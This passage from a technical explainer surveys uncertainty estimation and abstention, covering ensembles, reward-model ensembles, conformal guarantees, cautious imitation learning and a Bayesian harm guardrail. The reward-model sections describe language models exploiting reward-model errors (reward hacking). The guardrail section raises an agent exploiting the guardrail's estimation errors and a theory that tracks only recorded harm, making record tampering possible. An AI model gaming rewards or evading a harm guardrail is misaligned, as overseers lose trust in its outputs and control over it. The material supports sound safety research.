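| 5 | (0.15, 0) | (0.315, 0.055) | 1 | 0.89 |

All five members classify the red oval pill as medicine A. Their scores differ slightly, so a disagreement threshold of zero would still flag the pill, but practical thresholds have to be higher. Weight decay would bring all five scores to about 0.8. A KWIK learner would abstain, because the pill's input, (3, −1), lies outside the span of the training inputs.

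More members would hardly help. With these starting weights, only about one seed in 80,000 produces a member that answers B. In general, if each seed finds the rival rule with probability $q$, an ensemble of $M$ members includes it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^M .$$

For $q = 0.2$, at least one of five members finds the rival rule about two times in three. For $q = 0.01$, the chance is only 5% with five members and about 40% with fifty. Training each member on a different random sample of the photographs wouldn't help, because colour and shape match perfectly in every sample. One labelled photograph of a red oval pill would show whether colour or shape determines the label.

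Varying the seed does reveal the ambiguity when training doesn't strongly favour either rule. If colour and shape were equally easy to extract, with inputs of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), training from zero would give a pill with conflicting cues a score of 0. Even tiny starting weights would then decide the answer, and about half the members would choose each medicine. Large starting weights have a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 1 in the original example, about a third of the members would answer B, and 87% of five-member ensembles would contain both answers. But how easily a network learns a rule is unrelated to whether the hospital wants that rule.

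### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examines the same problem in real networks. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Engineers often treat these predictors as interchangeable, but they can behave quite differently in use. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. The resulting networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracies varied much more on corrupted ones.

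This case suits an ensemble. The training data didn't determine how a network would handle corrupted photographs, so networks trained from different seeds handled them differently. Comparing their predictions could reveal this before anyone had labelled the photographs.

The paper distinguishes these failures from structural ones, which all seeds share. A network fails structurally if, for example, a shortcut improves its accuracy on the training distribution, so that every good solution uses it. The pill classifier doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its data leave the choice of rule completely open, which makes the problem underspecified, yet all five members fail the same way. Seeds may therefore agree because the data settle the answer, or because the training procedure picks the same answer each time when the data leave it open. The predictions alone aren't enough to tell which.

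### Confidence far from the training data

Some shared errors come from the form of the network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the softmax confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost every direction away from the origin. The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one.
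2. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. Within that region, the gap between the scores of two classes changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The class whose score rises fastest pulls ahead without limit, and the softmax gives it almost all the probability.

For example, if the gap between two classes' scores is $\alpha/2$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The theorem requires only that no two classes' scores have the same slope in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out, since a temperature of 2 gives the same confidences at twice the distance. Abstaining when confidence is low does not catch these inputs either.

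Averaging several networks has a limited effect, because the ensemble's uncertainty scores barely respond to how unfamiliar an input is once it is far enough from familiar data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition on the networks' slopes, an ensemble's class variance, entropy and mutual information all approach fixed values as one feature of the input becomes extreme. The same holds for Monte Carlo dropout.

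The fixed value depends on how the members vote. If each of five members is certain of one of two classes, the vote can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

| Votes | Averaged confidence | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

An ensemble flags an input strongly if its members happen to split, but members that have learned the same trend will all predict the same answer with high confidence. Multiplying the red oval pill's input by ten, to (30, −10), raises the five members' scores to between 5.9 and 9.5. If a sigmoid turned these scores into probabilities, every member's probability for medicine A would be at least 99.7%. The variance of the raw scores would be 100 times as large as before, but the difference between the probabilities would almost disappear. Disagreement can therefore increase with distance in a regression ensemble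 and vanish in a classification ensemble with the same weights.

Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty when they tested a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble on artificial two-dimensional data. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose members train towards different random draws from the prior. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the greater diversity of its members explains the difference.

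Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. Networks can still be overconfident within those limits, so the researchers proposed training them to have low confidence on noise. Half the images in each training batch are noise. Near each noise image, an algorithm searches for the image on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers the confidence on that image. The method also reduced confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets. It relies on noise being a useful substitute for the unfamiliar inputs that matter. That would be doubtful for the pill classifier, because a red oval pill looks far more like the training photographs than like noise.

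### Reward models from one pretrained base

Shared errors matter especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that get high rewards. This process tends to find responses whose rewards are too high, so the reward model's inputs are close to the adversarial inputs of the KWIK definition. Past some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the responses' real quality falls, which is known as overoptimization.

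Disagreement among several reward models might warn of such responses. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how closely disagreement follows error. They made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all its weights on a random selection of about half the available human comparisons of summaries, drawn separately for each copy.

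In one experiment, an oracle was trained on the full dataset and its probabilities were treated as the truth, so that errors could be measured exactly. The ensemble then learned from labels sampled from the oracle. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. In the best case, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error, even though the ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated on human labels. Disagreement also didn't help in choosing what to label. A model trained on the 4,096 comparisons on which members disagreed most was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

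Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few examples because it stays close to that model, so they conjecture a trade-off between learning efficiently and getting useful disagreement. They tested only summarization and did not compare their ensemble with one built from several pretrained models.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and those with different pretraining seeds did best. This supports the suspicion that members built on the same pretrained model share errors that come from it. But even separately pretrained members had similar patterns of error, and the language model trained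 on their scores learned to exploit those errors.

### What a cautious reward can prevent

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported stronger results. They trained five reward models from one pretrained base, changing only the random final layer and the order of the data, and combined their rewards in three ways. One was the mean and another was the lowest reward from any member. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement,

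$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r_m-\bar r)^2 ,$$

where $r_m$ is member $m$'s reward and $\bar r$ is the mean. The following invented example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, compares the three on an honest response and two misleading ones.

| Response | True quality | Members' rewards | Mean | Lowest | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
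| Fools one member | 1 | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |
| Fools all five | 0 | 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

The mean ranks the response that one member overrates above the honest response. The two cautious methods correct this, but all three methods score the worst response highest, because the rewards alone don't show whether the members are all correct or all making the same error.

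A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training comparisons. For the runs with noisy labels, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest reward is returned. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious method showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

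When reinforcement learning changed the language model itself, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it without noticeably reducing response quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

These gains are compatible with Gleave and Irving's weak correlations, even though both ensembles shared a base, because the two studies used disagreement on different inputs. Gleave and Irving measured it on ordinary summaries, whereas picking the best of 12,500 responses favours those that one reward model happens to overrate by a wide margin. Other members are unlikely to make the same accidental error, so even a modest ensemble can catch it. The experiment is less suited to detecting systematic errors.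 If the large model and the small ones all overrated long answers, for example, longer answers would count as an improvement.

### Newer reward ensembles

Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three full reward models with one model that has three final layers, called heads. A larger reward model rated the quality of the two versions' results as similar. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports another group's finding that low-rank adapters, which also change the inner layers, protected better against reward hacking than separate heads did. The same paper notes that attempts to strengthen a single reward model can leave its systematic biases in place.

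Reward models that share most of their network can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one frozen language model and measured how much their rewards for the same response varied. On four sets of test questions, the variances ranged from 3 to 14. The paper treats this as substantial disagreement among models trained on the same data.

Raw variance can be misleading here. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding the same constant to both has no effect. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 1 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 7. The variance for each response is 4, yet both heads prefer the second response by the same margin. Some of the measured variance may therefore be harmless. Variance can also miss errors, because all ten heads depend on the same frozen features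 and none of them can use a distinction that those features omit.

### Repeated answers and other language models

For a large language model, it is much easier to draw several answers from one model than to train several models. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), uses such samples:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
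2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

If six of ten answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, the entropy over meanings is 1.30 bits. If all ten make the same claim in different words, the entropy is zero, because grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from counting as uncertainty.

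The samples all come from one set of weights, so they are not the members of a deep ensemble. In the entropy split, semantic entropy corresponds to the entropy of a single member's prediction, not to the mutual information between members. It can reflect missing knowledge, because a model with no basis for an answer often spreads its probability over several guesses. But it can also be high when the model knows many correct answers, for instance when someone asks it to name any French city.

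A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample, which makes the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their claims to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A second model can sometimes reveal a consistent error. If one model always gives 1912 as the date of an event and another always gives 1921, each has zero semantic entropy, but the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is 1 bit when the two models are weighted equally.

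Asking a second model helps only if it has not learned the same falsehood. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between larger, more accurate models from different developers. Making networks larger may also reduce disagreement within a single family, as Kirsch found when he widened networks trained on the same digits. Asking a second model is therefore a stronger check than asking the first one again, but the two answers are far from independent evidence.

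### Training members to disagree

If ordinary training does not find the rival rule, researchers can search for it directly. The Arbital article on inductive ambiguity suggested blocking the concept a model had already learned and training again. Two methods from 2022 do something similar with unlabelled inputs.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues' *Agree to Disagree*, trains members one after another. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. For two classes, if the members give the first class probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, each unlabelled input adds a multiple of

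$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

to the second member's loss. The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two predictions would differ. Suppose the first member gives the red oval pill a 90% probability of being medicine A. The penalty is 1.71 if the second member agrees exactly, and 0.20 if it gives 10% instead.

In the linear example, a member that gives 1 for the red round pill and −1 for the red oval pill must have weights of (0, 1), which is the shape rule. The learner now has both rules and can abstain on the pill on which they conflict. If the pressure to disagree is stronger, training might continue to weights such as (−2/3, 3), which treat red as evidence against medicine A. This member also fits the training data, but a pharmacist would no longer consider its rule plausible.

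DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several heads together on one network. Every head fits the labels, and an extra loss term makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs independent of each other. If those inputs have two colours and two shapes, with equal numbers of all four combinations, two heads that both use colour share 1 bit of information, but a colour head and a shape head share none. A head that always gave the same answer would also be independent of the others, so another term keeps each head's share of predictions for each class close to an expected value. DivDis then uses a few labels to choose a head. A learner that can abstain could instead ask for those labels when its heads disagree.

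Both methods need unlabelled inputs on which the rival rules make different predictions. If the hospital's unlabelled photographs, like the labelled ones, showed only red round pills and blue oval pills, no head could separate colour from shape. DivDis also needs a reasonable estimate of the share of each class. Neither method shows which of the resulting rules is correct.

Forced disagreement can also be meaningless. Suppose the unlabelled pills were photographed on a new green tray. A flexible network could fit all the training labels and reverse its answer whenever the tray appeared. The learner would then abstain on ordinary red round pills. The hypothesis class is again too large, since a network that can represent almost any function can fit the opposite of almost any answer. The methods work to the extent that the network learns shape more easily than a rule about trays, so they still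 depend on its bias toward simple features.

### Searching for different architectures

Members can also differ in design. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, automated the choice of designs. Their evolutionary version works as follows:

1. Train a population of networks with randomly chosen architectures.
2. Select a small group from the population that makes a good ensemble on validation data.
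3. Copy the architecture of one network from that group, make a random change to it, and train the new network. Add it to the population and remove the oldest network.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then build the final ensemble from all the networks trained. Start with none, and at each step add the network that most improves the ensemble's validation loss.

The table compares this version with four alternatives on CIFAR-10. Every ensemble has ten members. Disagreement is the share of images on which two members choose different classes, divided by their average error rate.

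| Ensemble | Error, ordinary images | Error, severe corruption | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One architecture, from random search | 10.8% | 41.1% | 0.82 |
| One architecture, AmoebaNet | 9.7% | 42.7% | 0.95 |
| One architecture, DARTS | 10.0% | 42.9% | 0.93 |
| Anchored ensemble, DARTS | 10.2% | 44.9% | 0.84 |
| Varied architectures | 9.4% | 37.4% | 0.94 |

Varying the architecture gave the lowest error in both conditions, and the advantage was larger on corrupted images. Zaidi and colleagues attribute the gains to greater diversity, but the last column only partly supports this. The AmoebaNet ensemble had about as much disagreement as the varied one, but its error on corrupted images was 5 percentage points higher.

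The selection data probably account for some of that gap. For the test on corrupted images, the search chose its final members using labelled validation images with other types of corruption. The architecture from random search had the same advantage, while AmoebaNet and DARTS did not. Varying the architecture reduced the error by 3.7 points compared with random search. The method assumes that the user can predict roughly what kind of shift will occur and obtain labelled examples of something similar. It also needs much more training, because it chose its ten networks for CIFAR-10 from 400 trained ones.

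Ordinary validation photographs would not help the search find the shape rule for the pills, because a network that used shape would classify them no better than one that used colour. Validation photographs of red oval pills would favour the shape rule, but only because of their labels, and the hospital could simply add those labelled photographs to the training set.

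## Guarantees, and the remaining distance from a knows-what-it-knows learner

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions don't reveal it. Any guarantee must therefore rely on something else, such as labelled data, user feedback or an assumption about the true rule. The least demanding methods use a labelled sample to limit the average error rate and work with any abstention score.

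### An error limit for any score

Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses a target selective risk and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and supplies $m$ labelled examples that were not in the training set.

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the answers $n$ above the threshold and the mistakes $k$ among them.
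3. Find the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}.$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Stop after $\lceil \log_2 m\rceil$ attempts.

If the true error rate were above $b$, seeing $k$ or fewer mistakes would be very unlikely, so $b$ is an upper limit on the selective risk. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts accounts for the search having several chances to go wrong.

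In the photograph example from the first section, the learner answered 800 of 1,000 photographs with 16 mistakes, an observed risk of 2%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit for that threshold is about 3.7%. A guarantee of 2% would have required at most 6 mistakes in the 800 answers.

Larger samples reduce this gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and set $\delta$ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of a separate test set with an error rate of 0.92%. With a target of 5%, it classified 96% with an error rate of 4.9%. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score reduces coverage or leaves the limit far above the target. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax confidence gave an error rate of 10%, while the variance from Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20%.

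Conformal abstention has a similar aim. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) write in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* that Yadkori and others coined the term for a method that limits mistakes as a share of all inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. For a limit of 2%, a simple version takes 999 labelled photographs and finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the learner gives wrong answers to at most 19 of them.

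The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new photographs is equally probable. Adding the new photograph to the 999 gives a set of 1,000, for which there is a lowest threshold that allows at most 20 mistakes. The new photograph is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those mistakes is at most 2%. The threshold from the 999 is at least as strict, because it allows at most 19 mistakes among them and the new photograph can add only one. But this limit counts mistakes among all inputs, and the error rate among the inputs answered can be higher. If the learner answers only 200 photographs in 1,000, 20 mistakes would be a selective risk of 10%.

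Both guarantees are averages, so the error rate can be much higher for some groups of questions. The 16 mistakes in 800 answers could include 12 of the learner's 20 answers about tanks in snow, an error rate of 60% for that group. Conformal guarantees also average over the labelled sample, so a user with an unlucky sample can get an error rate above the stated limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit holds for the user's own sample, except with probability $\delta$.

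### Extra information for shifted data

*KMM-CP* (2026) describes exchangeability as "rarely realistic in practice". If only the mix of inputs changes, and each input's labels keep the same probabilities, the learner can correct for the shift by giving each labelled example a weight of

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the old and new inputs.

For example, 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs are clear and 100 are foggy. At some threshold, the learner answers 800 clear ones with 8 mistakes and 50 foggy ones with 5, for a selective risk of 1.5%. At a new site, half the photographs are foggy. Each foggy example then has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each clear one a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The weighted risk is

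$$\frac{0.56\times 8 + 5\times 5}{0.56\times 800 + 5\times 50} \approx 4.2\%,$$

so the learner needs a stricter threshold at the new site.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced these weights for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single answer. The ordinary version scores each label by how badly it fits the input and returns every label whose score is at or below a cutoff. The cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$th smallest score among $n$ labelled examples, which is the 90th smallest when $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The set then contains the right label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that weighting raises the cutoff when difficult inputs become more common, which makes the sets larger, and lowers the cutoff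 when easy inputs become more common.

The result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires a known density ratio, but users usually have to estimate it. The labelled data must also include every kind of input found in the new data. If no labelled photograph is foggy, the weight for foggy photographs is $0.5/0$, which is undefined. The red oval pill in the previous section has the same problem.

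Even a finite ratio can weaken a guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the two distributions are almost the same, but the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the labelled sample were 21 times smaller, so 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 48.

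*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction on new inputs. Its algorithm takes labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. If the true rule belongs to a class of bounded VC dimension, the algorithm makes few errors on the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs like the training data. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a learner facing arbitrary test inputs needs both the option to abstain and access to those inputs.

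The unlabelled inputs help because the learner can search for a rule that fits the training labels but contradicts the learner's answers on many of those inputs. If a hospital supplied 500 photographs of red oval pills, the shape rule would contradict the colour rule on every one, and the learner could abstain on them all. The guarantee allows this because it limits abstentions only on inputs like the training data. The method is hard to apply to neural networks because their VC dimension is usually huge compared with the number of examples, and because the algorithm is efficient only if the learner can reliably find the rule in the class that best fits the data.

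Feedback from users is another substitute for exchangeability. In the method of Lee and colleagues, an adversary chooses each question, and a language model either answers it or abstains. After an answer, the user gives a thumbs up or down. The learner has a grid of possible confidence thresholds and gradually favours those with lower losses. For a target risk $\alpha$ and a setting $\lambda$, the losses are

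$$0 \text{ for a right answer},\qquad \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} \text{ for a wrong one},\qquad \frac{1+\lambda\alpha}{1+\lambda} \text{ for abstaining}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, a mistake has a loss of 0.99 and an abstention has a loss of 0.11, about a ninth as much. These losses resemble those in Chow's rule.

A single response gives information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same answer and led to the same feedback. With 1,000 thresholds, this reduces the theoretical bound on the extra loss from learning by a factor of about 32.

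Lee and colleagues prove that after $T$ questions, the number of mistakes exceeds $\alpha$ times the number of answers by at most the order of $\sqrt T$. If $\alpha$ were 10%, the excess were exactly $\sqrt T$, and the learner answered half the questions, its selective risk would be 12% after 10,000 questions and 10.2% after a million. The excess mistakes could all come in the first few hundred answers, so the guarantee suits a service that can tolerate early mistakes and learn from them.

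### The two kinds of learner compared

The table compares a deep ensemble whose threshold comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure with a learner that satisfies the KWIK definition.

| | Ensemble with a threshold | KWIK learner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each answer | No guarantee for a single answer, only a limit on the average error rate | Every answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run |
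| Order of inputs | Inputs must come from the same distribution as the labelled sample | Any order, including one an adversary chooses |
| Bound on abstentions | None | At most $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ |
| Hypothesis class | No assumption | Must contain the true rule |
| Labels needed | One labelled sample in advance | The correct output after each abstention |
| Computing cost | Training and running several networks | Manageable for some simple classes, otherwise usually prohibitive |

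The ensemble's guarantee has one advantage over the KWIK guarantee in that it doesn't depend on realizability. If all the members share a false rule, their mistakes on familiar data appear in the labelled sample and raise the limit, whereas the KWIK guarantee fails without warning. But the labelled sample can't reveal mistakes on kinds of input it doesn't contain.

### Hypotheses that five members miss

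In the linear example without noise, an ensemble can abstain exactly where a KWIK learner does. In general it can't, partly because it consults so few hypotheses. Suppose hypotheses with 1% of the posterior probability disagree with the rest about an input. Five independent samples from the posterior would all miss them with probability $0.99^5$, or 95%, and the ensemble would be unanimous. For a 95% chance of including at least one dissenter, the number of samples $M$ must satisfy

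$$1 - 0.99^M \geq 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 samples.

| Posterior share of dissenters | Chance that five samples miss them all | Samples for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

The KWIK enumeration algorithm abstains as long as any hypothesis that fits the data disagrees with the others, however small its share. Real ensembles may do worse than the table suggests, because random seeds don't draw independent samples from a posterior. Only about one seed in 80,000 produced a model that learned the shape rule for the pills, although the data supported the shape and colour rules equally well.

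Ignoring a 1% minority is sometimes reasonable. Suppose there are 100 equally probable hypotheses and 100 inputs, and each hypothesis predicts "yes" on its own input and "no" on the others. An ensemble of five different hypotheses abstains on five inputs and answers "no" on the other 95. There is a 95% chance that one of those answers is wrong, so the selective risk is about 1%. An enumeration learner makes no mistakes but may have to abstain on 99 inputs before it finds the right hypothesis. The ensemble is the better choice if a mistake is about as bad as ten abstentions, but the enumeration learner is better if a mistake would be disastrous.

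### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

A learner could compare all of its most probable hypotheses, rather than a sample that might miss the ones that disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents such a learner, which imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and asks that person to act when it is unsure. Its environment never resets, so one bad action can change everything that follows.

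The learner has a finite or countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with a posterior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

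Suppose the only actions are "left" and "right", and three models with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 give "left" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner ignores the third model. The lowest remaining probabilities are 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right, so it asks with probability 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps the third model, both minimums are 0.1, and it asks with probability 0.8. Five samples from the posterior would miss the third model 77% of the time.

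Cohen and colleagues prove several results in terms of $w$, the prior weight of the true model, and $\theta_t$, the probability of asking at step $t$.

- With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model is always among the top models.
- The expected value of $\sum_t \theta_t^3$ is at most $|A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w+12)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The learner therefore asks less and less often.
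- As long as the true model stays among the top models, the learner's probabilities approach the demonstrator's.
- If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it also remains unlikely with the learner acting. This requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The last result applies directly to disasters, and nobody has to list them in advance. If the demonstrator almost never does something, for whatever reason, the learner is unlikely to do it either.

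These results are weaker than KWIK in one respect, because the total number of questions can be infinite. If $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the sum of cubes is finite, but the number of questions reaches about 2,000 in the first million steps and keeps growing without limit.

The bound can also be much too large to be useful. In a toy example, the learner imitates a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients. There are 531,441 possible models, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. The bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the run has only 32,768 steps. The learner actually made about 487 queries, roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client left because of bad recommendations in any of 20 runs.

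Asking many questions at the start can improve the bound. If half of the posterior weight is on models that the next answer will rule out, that answer doubles the weight of the true model, and 20 such answers multiply it by about a million. Early questions don't help if nearly all the models make the same predictions at first.

The main obstacle for neural networks is realizability, the requirement that the set of models include the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues accept that meeting this requirement is infeasible in many contexts. The designer also needs to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, whose value nobody knows. Ranking every weight setting of a large network by posterior probability is impossible, and five trained networks can't replace that ranking, because the proof requires the true model to be among those the learner consults.

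### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that blocks an AI system's actions when they might cause harm. The paper compares the possible theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. To be sure of not underestimating the danger, the committee can use the highest probability of harm that any credible member gives.

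The following invented example has three theories about one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Averaging over the posterior gives a 3.6% probability of harm, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues prove results for two main alternatives to averaging.

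The first theorem applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's estimate of the probability of harm. Here that is the second theory, and its estimate is 20%. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate the guardrail uses, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

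The second allows the observations to depend on one another and on the system's own actions. It uses the same set of top theories as the imitation learner. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among those theories, for any action. With $\alpha = 0.005$, all three theories are in the set and the highest estimate is 90%.

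Both theorems require the true theory to have non-zero prior weight, and both can make the system too cautious. In an experiment, an agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With only 1,024 possible reward rules, the posterior could be computed exactly. A guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem's advantage is thus its protection against a wrong majority, but getting that protection means blocking many actions.

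The top theories can also include ones that no past observation could distinguish. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records harm. The two make identical predictions until the recording fails, much as colour and shape always matched in the pill photographs. With high probability, for small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay in the set until the first failure. If tampering with the records is harmful according to the theory about real harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

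For neural networks, the posterior is again the main difficulty. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate it, but finding the top theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The estimates would also contain errors, which an agent might learn to exploit when choosing its actions. The previous section's rule of taking the lowest reward from five reward models is similar but has no guarantee.

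### Learning from pairs of outcomes

The methods above need the true rule to be in the hypothesis class. Another approach is to collect more informative data. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on two independent responses to each input, such as labels from two people. The model predicts the first response, then the second after seeing the first. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first response can't improve its prediction of the second, so any improvement means it didn't know them.

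This method can detect the missing knowledge in the earlier example of two unrecorded factories, whose parts fail 10% and 90% of the time, where an ensemble's disagreement was zero. Suppose the parts now come in pairs from the same factory. Both parts in a pair fail with probability $(0.1^2+0.9^2)/2 = 0.41$. After one failure, the probability that the second part fails is therefore $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. Johnson and colleagues measure the missing knowledge about a response $y$ by

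$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \text{ again} \mid y) - p(y)\big] = 0.5 \times (0.82-0.5) = 0.16 .$$

This equals the variance of the true failure probabilities, which are each 0.4 away from 0.5. If every part's true failure probability were 0.5, the first outcome would not help predict the second, and $V$ would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this relation holds in general. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the average squared distance between its predicted probability and the true one equals the average of $V$. A learner can use this to decide when to abstain. For example, if $V = 0.0004$, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the true probability differs from the prediction by more than 0.1 in at most 4% of such cases. The proof assumes nothing about the true rule and holds even if the model is too simple to represent it. In one of their tests, an ensemble and a Gaussian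 process with an unsuitable prior both became confident in a wrong answer as the data increased, while the model trained on pairs gave uncertainty estimates that matched its error.

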